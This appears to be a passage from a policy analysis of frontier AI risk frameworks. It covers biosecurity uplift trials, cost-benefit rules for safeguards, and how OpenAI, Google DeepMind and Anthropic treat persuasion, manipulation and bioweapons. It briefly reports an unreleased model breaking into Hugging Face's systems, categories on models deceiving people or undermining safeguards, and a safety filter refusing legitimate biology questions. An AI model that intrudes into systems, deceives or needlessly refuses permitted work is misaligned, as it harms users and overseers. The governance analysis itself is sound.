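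A fall of one third seems reasonable, and perhaps a little large, even though the forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated the AI group's success rate fivefold. The question covered every outbreak that people cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. If such causes made up two thirds of the original 0.3%, proof that AI will never help a novice would have lowered the estimate only to 0.2%. The forecasters also had to allow for three more years of progress in AI.

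It is harder to say how much of the fall the trial caused, because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers by the second survey. The fall is also small compared with their disagreement in the first survey, when a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, it would be 1.3%. Like preregistration, such answers commit people before they know the result.

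People may not revise their estimates as they predict, however. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked their panel a very similar question later that year, the median was 0.3% again. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to revise their estimate as predicted, but it is a reason to ask the same people the same question before and after a test result.

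To decide about one scenario, the keeper needs to ask a narrower question than any of these, such as how likely a novice is to cause an epidemic with AI that the same person couldn't have caused without it. Another way to answer it is to estimate the probability of each step in the scenario and multiply them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for lone attackers. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

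The links can affect each other. In Righetti's model, giving more graduates the skill leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and making more of them willing leaves the figure below 33,000. Doing both brings it above 100,000. People may be more willing to try something they think they can do, so a trial that lowers the estimate for skill may also justify lowering the estimate for willingness.

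### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Once the keeper has a new estimate, a simple rule connects it to a decision. A safeguard is worth keeping as long as

probability × loss × share prevented > cost.

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) uses this rule to judge defenses against hijackers. The probability is the chance of a successful attack without the safeguard. A company therefore can't enter zero just because nothing has happened, since its filter may be the reason. The cost should include the filter's harm to legitimate users.

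The table applies the rule to the bank that fears voice cloning and to AI help for novice attackers. The $100 billion figure comes from Righetti's report, and the other figures are illustrative. In each case, the keeper starts with a 10% chance that today's AI makes the scenario possible. The test result is then 13 times as likely if the scenario isn't possible as if it is, which lowers the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 117, or a 0.85% chance.

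| | Voice cloning at the bank | AI help for novice attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss if AI makes it possible | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Share the safeguard prevents | Half | Half |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Yearly benefit before the test (10%) | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| Yearly benefit after the test (0.85%) | $42,000 | $420 million |
| Chance at which benefit equals cost | 2% | 0.1% |

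The bank can let its two listeners go, while the AI company should keep its filter, even though both started with the same doubts and got the same evidence. Lowering the biological scenario to its break-even chance of 0.1% would take evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of about 111 to 1. Two independent tests at 13 to 1 would be enough, because likelihood ratios multiply and 13 × 13 is 169. But two trials that use the same chatbots and the same sort of volunteers would share their flaws, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the combined evidence.

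The answer also depends on figures that a trial of novices can't improve. Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the yearly loss. At the bottom of that range, the filter's benefit after the test is $42 million, which is less than it costs. At the top, it is $4.2 billion. The share of the loss that the filter prevents is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered it to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Both measures together therefore reduced the estimate by about two thirds, so the filter shouldn't be credited with the whole reduction.

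### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Multiplying probability by loss seems to let anyone defend any safeguard by imagining a big enough disaster. If a safeguard might prevent a $10 trillion loss, a one-in-a-million chance that it will do so justifies spending $10 million a year, and nobody can measure a chance that small.

According to Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), something like this happened in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They estimate that the country spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security in ten years, and they accuse officials of concentrating on the worst case while ignoring how unlikely it was. The Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target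 that nobody would attack could therefore still qualify for protection, whereas multiplying the two scores would have given it zero.

Mueller and Stewart blame how people use such calculations, not the calculations themselves. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who points out that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but a country that doesn't build one might run out of power. Similarly, a filter on biology questions might stop a terrorist, or it might delay the scientist who would have ended the next pandemic. Anyone who counts the first remote possibility has to count the second too, and then it is no longer obvious that the filter does more good than harm.

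The rule can also lead us to reject a safeguard against a catastrophe. The attacks of 2001 cost up to $200 billion, and Stewart and Mueller asked what it is worth paying to prevent a repeat. A second barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for the whole American fleet. It would pay for itself if such an attack would otherwise succeed more than once in 200 years. The air marshals who travel on some flights guard against the same danger but cost $1.2 billion a year, about 90 times as much. They would be worth it only if they faced more than two attacks a year that would otherwise succeed.

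These replies work better for hijackings than for engineered epidemics. People can judge whether to expect a repeat of 2001 more often than once in 200 years, because they know roughly how often terrorists have tried. They have much less evidence for judging whether the chance that a chatbot makes an epidemic possible is above or below 0.1%. The keeper can at least write down how strong the evidence would have to be to retire the scenario, and whether any practical test could produce it. If none could, the keeper should say in the framework that the scenario stays because of what is at stake, so that readers don't assume it is likely.

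Comparing scenarios helps to divide a fixed budget, but it doesn't solve this problem. Mueller and Stewart note that a tsunami is more likely to hit New York than Columbus, Ohio. New York should still find out how likely a tsunami is before it spends a lot of money on defenses.

### Setting an expiry date

A null result about AI loses value as new models come out. The keeper can put a date on this with a hazard rate, which is the chance that something will happen in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. Here it is the chance that a new model gives novices the help that the tested models didn't. If the hazard rate is h, then

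confidence after t months = confidence at the time of the test × (1 − h)ᵗ.

Suppose that after a trial, the keeper is 95% confident that current models don't give novices a dangerous amount of help, and decides that the result expires when that confidence falls below 80%.

| Months since the test | Confidence if h is 1.2% | Confidence if h is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 88% | 79% |
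| 12 | 82% | 66% |
| 24 | 71% | 46% |

At 3% a month, the result expires in a little under six months, which fits METR's proposal to run such trials twice a year. At 1.2% a month, it expires in about 14 months.

The slower rate is a rough reading of what Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The 2030 figure is about twice the 2025 success rate, and treating that as an even chance of a doubling within five years gives a rate of about 1.2% a month. However, o3 beat the earlier survey's forecast by years, and newer models have stopped making some of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's chats. Both are good reasons to choose a faster rate.

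The keeper should count a result's age from the end of the test, not from publication. Active Site finished its trial on August 22, 2025, and published it the following February. At 3% a month, the result expired at around the time it was published. At 1.2%, it expired in late October 2026. Expiry doesn't mean that chatbots now help novices make viruses, but the keeper can no longer cite the trial as current evidence for a low estimate, and has to find a newer test or move back toward the estimate from before the trial.

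The 80% cutoff was arbitrary, and the cost rule gives a better one. The bank's listeners are worth paying for once the chance that voice cloning works exceeds 2%, and the test lowered that chance to 0.85%. If new cloning programs have a 1% chance each month of beating the voice check, the estimate will reach 2% in about five weeks. At 0.1% a month, it will take almost a year. The bank can handle either case inexpensively by trying each new program on its own system. A laboratory trial is too expensive to repeat that often, so a keeper who relies on one needs the estimate to start further below the cutoff.

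How much a late test matters depends on whether the developer can undo a release. METR's proposal assumes it can. If a trial shows that a model on the developer's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, and they can keep building tools that make it more useful. A developer who plans to release a model for download therefore needs a test result with enough margin to cover those later improvements.

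## Choosing a new status in the risk framework

After lowering a risk estimate, the framework's maintainer still has to decide what to do with the scenario's entry. There are six options, ranging from leaving the entry alone to deleting it. The maintainer can combine them, for instance by narrowing a scenario and then handing over what remains.

| Status | What it means | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
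| Keep | The scenario stays a tracked category, with tests and required safeguards | The risk still justifies the cost, even if the latest test was reassuring |
| Narrow | The keeper rewrites the entry to cover only the versions that survived testing | One route to the harm failed and another didn't |
| Split | One entry becomes two, each with its own links, tests and status | The evidence, the attackers or the safeguards differ between versions |
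| Watch list | Someone monitors the scenario, but it triggers no required safeguards | The harm would be severe, but current systems seem far from causing it |
| Hand over | Another team or policy takes the scenario | The harm is real but too small for the framework, or other tools suit it better |
| Retire | Nobody monitors the scenario, and the keeper files the reason | A necessary link is false and no other route remains |

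A watch list is easy to confuse with a handover because both remove the scenario from the tracked categories. The people who run the framework keep monitoring a scenario on a watch list and can return it to full review, whereas after a handover other people deal with it in other ways. At the bank that fears voice cloning, the fraud desk would refund victims and add up the losses, but it wouldn't test new cloning programs. A handover also requires somebody to accept the work. If the security staff cross voice cloning off their list without telling the fraud desk, they have retired the scenario, even if they call it a handover.

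### Matching the status to the kind of failure

The choice depends on which of the four kinds of failure the evidence shows, and on the answer to one further question.

| What the evidence shows | Question to ask next | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism doesn't work | Is there another route to the same harm? | Narrow the scenario to that route | Retire it |
| The effect is too weak to matter | Could many small harms add up to a severe one? | Watch list, with someone recording the total | Hand it to a policy on ordinary harms, or retire it if no harm is left to manage |
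| It didn't work on the systems tested | Is the risk still high enough to justify the safeguards? | Keep it, with an expiry date on the test result | Watch list |
| The harm didn't appear by the predicted date | Could safeguards, a lack of attempts or poor detection explain that? | Keep it and correct the date | Find out why, then use the row that fits |

If versions of a scenario had different test results, the keeper should split the scenario before using the table, because no single row will fit all of them.

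AI help for novice biologists counts as a scenario that didn't work on the systems tested, because the Active Site trial found no clear benefit from the models of 2025. It stays in the framework because, on the illustrative figures used earlier, a filter was still worth about eight times its cost after a reassuring test.

OpenAI's cybersecurity category shows how quickly such a test result can go out of date. Less than 17 months after OpenAI's reassuring verdict of April 2025, its *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI had kept the category, it already had a threshold to compare Astra with and a rule for what to do when a model crossed it.

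The keeper can retire the version of the threat model in which AI fits messages to each voter's psychology, because the effect is too weak. Small losses from fraud add up as the calls multiply, but this effect doesn't grow in the same way. A campaign that sends fitted messages to ten times as many voters will change more minds, but fitting still adds less than half a percentage point among the people who get them. The misuse of personal data can be left to data protection law.

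The deepfake scenario did not happen by its predicted date, and nobody has established why. The evidence against it is weakest for close local votes, so the keeper can narrow the entry to those. A stolen local election is serious, but it is far below the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework covers, so the narrowed scenario belongs with whoever handles election policy. That team should also know that refusals by AI tools may have helped in 2024.

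### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is the clearest case of a company removing a risk from its framework. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the revised version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, says a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

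In April 2025, OpenAI introduced its five criteria and dropped the persuasion category, saying that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, for *Fortune*, that the company would no longer assess models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

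OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies because of how it had defined the framework's scope. It cited no experiment in which AI had failed to persuade, and it said it would keep studying the subject. The removal is therefore not evidence that AI persuasion is harmless.

OpenAI also didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is the most likely, because the explanation refers to the company's definition of severe harm, and a manipulated election has no obvious death toll or financial cost. But Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical ground for exclusion was the requirement that a harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, which suggests that it fails the measurability criterion. The argument that propaganda is nothing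 new is weaker, because OpenAI counts a harm as new if existing tools couldn't cause it on the same scale or at the same cost, and no campaign could afford to have a person talk at length with every voter.

Without knowing which criterion persuasion failed, readers can't tell when it should return to the framework. A better test of persuasiveness would be enough if it failed on measurability, but not if it failed on severity, which would require evidence that persuasion can cause deaths on a large scale. Anyone who removes a scenario from a framework should name the criterion it fails and give the evidence.

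### Whether the move was right

The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, and called the risk more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks. It is ambivalent because the ability to persuade can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories. That chatbot and one that spreads conspiracy theories would both score high on a test that measured only how far a chatbot moves opinion.

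*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" but endorses the removal of persuasion. It expresses little worry about AI changing people's views, and somewhat more about AI that manipulates and deceives.

OpenAI's approach also suits the main open question about persuasion by conversation, which is whether many people will talk politics with a chatbot set up to persuade them. A company can answer this question by monitoring its product after release and publishing what it finds, but not by running laboratory tests beforehand.

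But monitoring can't entirely replace the old tests, because OpenAI can't use it to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it to the public. Terms of service also don't bind someone who downloads another developer's free model and runs it on a laptop. Testing OpenAI's own models wouldn't stop that person either, but it might give others some warning of what free models will soon be able to do.

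Mowshowitz mainly objects that the harm may not stay reversible. People can usually undo a bad decision once they see its effects, but if an AI has persuaded them that it was good, they may not want to, and they may resist anyone who tries. He accepts that other teams and society should deal with risks at the old Medium level, but thinks OpenAI should remain responsible from the High level up. He expects the harm to become hard to reverse well below the Critical level. The experiments on political conversation don't settle whether he is right, because they measured shifts in opinion and not whether people would later resist changing course. Still, a framework for preparing for future models should cover abilities that no model has yet, as OpenAI's does for biology.

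Other critics objected to the timing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A company that removes a category can answer this suspicion by publishing its last test results, how far they were from the threshold, and whether they were rising. Readers could then distinguish a removal after two years of flat scores from one made just below the threshold.

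Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI's decision on persuasion ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Harm to such groups can be hidden in an average effect. But many of those harms would be too small in total for a framework about catastrophes, so they call for a good policy outside it. Shyam Krishna, who studies AI governance at RAND Europe, was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its existing usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's power to persuade there was "still a contested issue".

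### The status OpenAI skipped

OpenAI had a milder option in Research Categories, which the same revision created for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They are the closest thing in its framework to a watch list, although a few of them can lead to extra safeguards when a model is dangerous in some other way. For each one, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on better measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where it can. A group of company leaders periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. Persuasion didn't get this status, which is one of Mowshowitz's complaints.

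OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower status because it couldn't test the risk properly, but it kept researching them because it expected the harm to be especially severe. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would need fissile material and specialized equipment. The same treatment would have made sense for persuasion if that risk was merely hard to measure. Leaving persuasion out was more consistent if the harm wasn't severe enough, but the old Critical threshold described an ability that could clearly do severe harm. For example, someone with a model that could convince almost anyone of anything could use it to persuade the guards at a dangerous laboratory to let them in.

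OpenAI could have avoided this problem by splitting the category, leaving covert influence campaigns to its investigators, who already look for them, and making extreme persuasion a Research Category. Parts of persuasion are still in the framework. "Long-range Autonomy" includes a model's ability to trick people when an attack requires it, and "Undermining Safeguards" includes deception. Both concern models that mislead people as a means to another goal, so they wouldn't cover a government that uses a persuasive chatbot on its own citizens.

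### Why Google DeepMind decided the opposite

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which covers powerful models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". The company gave the risk a Critical Capability Level, its term for the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still includes it.

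Google DeepMind also built tests for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people, then measured whether participants changed their choices in simulated investments or their preferences among dietary supplements. They also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics with and without instructions to do so. The company has used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

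The studies show that researchers can at least partly measure manipulation before release, but that doing so is hard. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so researchers could infer little about elections from a low score on investments. King also notes that behavior in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

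New evidence does not explain the companies' disagreement well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, came out after another year of experiments and still says that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation. Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. That motive is hard to rule out, but Google also seeks revenue, so the motive alone does not explain why the two companies disagree.

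A better explanation is that the companies set different conditions for including a risk. OpenAI defines severe harm numerically and wants mature tests before it tracks a risk. Google DeepMind gives no number for "large scale harm" and selects areas where early research suggests that future models may cause it. King calls the manipulation level "exploratory", a word that would also suit OpenAI's Research Categories. So the companies are closer than their announcements suggest, and the main difference is that Google DeepMind includes in its framework a manipulation risk it doesn't yet understand well.

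They also seem to have had different scenarios in mind. OpenAI's replacements for the category, such as investigating influence operations and supporting laws on labeling AI content, are suited to countering a propagandist who uses AI to produce material for other people. King writes that Google DeepMind's level concerns changes in belief through "direct human-AI interactions". Monitoring accounts may be the right response to the propagandist, while a test with human participants is the right way to find out how a chatbot affects its user. Each company may have made a sensible decision about the scenario it was considering.

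### Manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

European rules brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But harmful manipulation remained one of the main risks. METR wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mostly on the Code's third draft, with four known risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025) revised the framework that November and kept the same four.

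OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's law on advanced AI, and it also covers those four risks. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the company's main framework. A single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage counts as severe harm, while the main framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

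Including manipulation has changed little in practice so far. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and describes three levels of danger. It does neither for manipulation, and it calls its approach exploratory. METR's example, by contrast, is for a developer that defines levels for every risk, describes the safeguards for each and estimates when its models will reach the higher ones.

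OpenAI therefore gives manipulation one status in a document written for regulators and another in the document it calls the foundation of its approach. Someone comparing companies could accurately report either that OpenAI covers manipulation or that it doesn't, so it is more useful to ask who tests for the risk and what the company must do if a model does badly.

### Splitting known weapons from novel ones

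Anthropic avoids some of these problems in biology by keeping two scenarios apart. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) has one threat model for existing chemical and biological weapons, in which individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to get them. It has another for novel weapons, in which better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert help, create something that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

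The split let Anthropic reach different conclusions about known and novel weapons. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. To keep people from using that knowledge to make known weapons, Anthropic filtered conversations, searched for ways around the filters, checked users who got exemptions, and protected the model against theft. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it relied on monitoring the model's abilities, because it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help even well-resourced teams make them. It still gave this risk a slightly worse rating, low "with substantial uncertainty". A single rating for "biological weapons" would have hidden either the strong safeguards against known weapons or the uncertainty about novel ones.

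OpenAI makes a similar distinction but puts the two dangers on one scale. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and the Critical level if it enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones or can do all the work itself. This scale suggests that a model will become useful to novices first. If experts benefit earlier, as critics of the Active Site trial argued, a company could take a null result with novices as reassurance about both levels. Separate threat models make it clearer that a trial with novices doesn't test whether the model helps experts.

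Splitting can also go wrong. Defenders of a failed scenario could keep it alive by splitting off an untested version, so the keeper should ask for a real difference in the attackers, evidence or safeguards before agreeing. Smaller scenarios are also easier to dismiss. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year, and the keeper splits one scenario into five versions, in each of which the filter prevents $20 million of expected losses a year. No single version justifies the filter, but across all five it prevents $100 million of expected losses, twice its cost. The keeper should therefore add up the losses prevented across all the versions before dropping any of them.

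### The frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "tracked" for different things, and neither uses it to mean a watch list. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are its highest status. Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 for significant risks that appear below its critical levels. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. It has set them for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

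| Document | Version | Manipulation | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025, with a revision planned | Handed to other policies | Tracked together with chemical weapons |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Included, without levels of danger | Three levels, shared with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, April 2026 | Exploratory critical level | Critical level and a lower tracked level, for the same four kinds of weapon |
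| Anthropic, *Risk Report* | February 2026 | Not one of its four main threat models | Separate threat models for known and novel weapons |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | One of four main risks | Included with the other three kinds of weapon |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* concentrates on a few catastrophic risks and omits manipulation. The company leaves manipulation and other concerns to its usage policy and research teams, much as OpenAI does with persuasion. Anthropic also says it deals with further legal requirements in separate documents.

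OpenAI's main framework is the entry most likely to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, after Astra's results and an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover security, monitoring and keeping models under human control, but don't mention persuasion. If the new version omits persuasion again, OpenAI could at least name the criterion that persuasion fails to meet.

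## Deciding which safeguards to remove

When a keeper takes a scenario off the tracked list, the framework stops requiring the safeguards that went with it. Someone still has to decide whether to remove them, and a lower risk estimate is only one factor in that decision. People often treat the two decisions as one. In an August 2026 Techdirt post tagged *deepfakes*, Mike Masnick argued that the EU's AI Act, which had led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text, was "aimed at a threat that never really materialized" and would mostly burden people who use AI properly. But lawmakers also gave fraud and impersonation as reasons for the Act's labeling rules, and a quiet election year is weak evidence about those risks.

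### Four questions about a safeguard

Suppose the bank that feared voice cloning gets a reassuring result from its test of cloning programs, and a manager wants to dismiss the two people who listen in on suspicious calls. The manager should first find out what else they do. If they have also been catching callers who trick elderly customers into revealing their passwords, the test result doesn't justify dismissing them.

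Before removing a safeguard, the developer should check whether it was active during the test. If it was, the test showed that the system is safe with the safeguard in place, which is a poor reason to remove it. The developer should also consider how much the safeguard costs to run, including staff salaries, and how much trouble it causes legitimate users.

The remaining question is how fast the bank could get the listeners back. Suppose tests show no danger today, but there is a chance h each month that it will appear. Removing a safeguard saves its monthly cost c. If the danger appears, the bank loses an amount L each month that the safeguard would have prevented, for the r months it takes to restore it. Removal pays if

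c > h × r × L.

The listeners cost $100,000 a year and would prevent $5 million in yearly losses. If h is 1%, dismissing them pays as long as the bank can replace them within two months. For the AI company in the earlier example, whose $50 million filter would prevent $50 billion in yearly losses, the limit is three days. Because r is measured from when the danger appears, it includes the time it takes to notice. A company that relies on laboratory trials lasting several months would notice far too late, even if it could switch the filter back on in a minute.

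### Anthropic's biology safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them if a model reached a certain level of ability, or if the company couldn't establish that it was well below that level. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed them. That September, it explained the choice in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Because the model did better on tests, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic science background develop weapons.

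Some of that evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. Anthropic had seen no uplift in a laboratory pilot the year before, but the pilot had only eight participants, all of whom did surprisingly well at fairly basic tasks. Anthropic took the pilot as weak evidence either way and helped sponsor a larger laboratory study.

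Anthropic had said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The Active Site trial, published in February 2026, doesn't support that conclusion. Novices with AI did no better in the trial, and safety filters can't explain this because the trial tested models without them. But the results are compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances. The trial also tested laboratory work, whereas the benefit Anthropic had measured was in planning. By the time the result came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Opus 4.6, which the trial hadn't tested.

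Anthropic's rule lets it turn protections on when it is unsure whether they are needed, but remove them only when it is confident they are not. That is reasonable when one mistake could start an epidemic. But no trial can show that AI gives novices no help at all, so protections under such a rule could become permanent by default. Anthropic could prevent this by setting in advance the largest amount of help it would treat as negligible, as researchers do in equivalence testing.

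The protections also have two parts, and Anthropic should decide on each separately. One is a filter that blocks a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is a set of more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. A thief might want the model for cyberattacks, so those controls should stay even if Anthropic retires every scenario about biology. The filter has fewer other uses, but a trial with novice biologists wouldn't be enough to justify removing it, because the trial doesn't test chemical weapons or help for experts.

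The filter's main drawback is that it sometimes refuses legitimate scientific questions, as Anthropic acknowledges. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the company reported that an early version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Most users would barely notice that refusal rate. But if 2% of requests concern biology and all the extra refusals fall on them, the filter would block 19% of biology questions, and a virologist might reasonably give up on the product. An average over all users can't show whether this happens, so a company should also report how often its filter refuses working biologists.

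A company can reduce the harm a filter does to legitimate users by exempting some of them. Anthropic, for example, lets some users work with models whose output the filters don't restrict. Exemptions probably suit university laboratories better than students or small companies, who may struggle to prove that their work is legitimate. But exemptions help many of the people the filter harms, and anonymous attackers still face it.

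### What courts have decided about election deepfake laws

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (cited in The Washington Times, 2026). The laws remained after the fears of 2024 faded, and several have since faced court challenges.

| Law | What the court did | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who spread deceptive election content | A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 | Unenforceable against the challengers |
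| California AB 2655, on large platforms | The same judge struck it down that month | California has appealed |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | An appeals court declined to suspend it in February 2026 | In force, with challenges continuing |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | A federal judge struck it down in January 2026 | Struck down |
| Montana's SB 25 | A federal judge blocked it for two challengers in September 2026 | In force for everyone else |

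No judge ruled against these laws because deepfakes had turned out to be harmless. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he found that the law was too vague and went further than it needed to. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and it let anyone who received a banned fake sue for damages.

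In the Montana case, a political committee had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Judge Susan Watters also found the interest in elections compelling but the law too broad. Her order let the committee run its planned ads for the general election, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

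AB 2655 would have made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates. Mendez ruled that it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. On appeal, some challengers also argue that California never proved that such content had deceived a single voter. If the appeals court considers that argument, the evidence from 2024 could affect whether the law survives.

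Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force, mostly for procedural reasons. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the subject's consent and with intent to influence the result. According to the appeals court opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), Christopher Kohls, who made a fake video of Kamala Harris, couldn't challenge the law because his video was labeled as parody and so wasn't a deepfake under the law. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the video without a label, could challenge it but was denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months to ask for one. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

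Kohls and Franson asked for a rehearing in March, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, the case page of their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk's company X has brought its own challenge. A judge rejected part of it because X hadn't shown that it was likely to break the law, MediaPost reports in *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its complaint, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss the amended version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

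California's laws can hardly explain why deepfakes did so little damage in 2024. AB 2839 took effect on September 17, and Mendez suspended it on October 2. AB 2655 wasn't due to start until January 2025, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. Losing these laws therefore removes little of what protected voters in 2024. Minnesota's law covered the whole 2024 campaign but didn't stop Franson from sharing the video. It may have deterred others, but comparing Minnesota with states that had no such law wouldn't show whether it did, because people in every state see the same posts.

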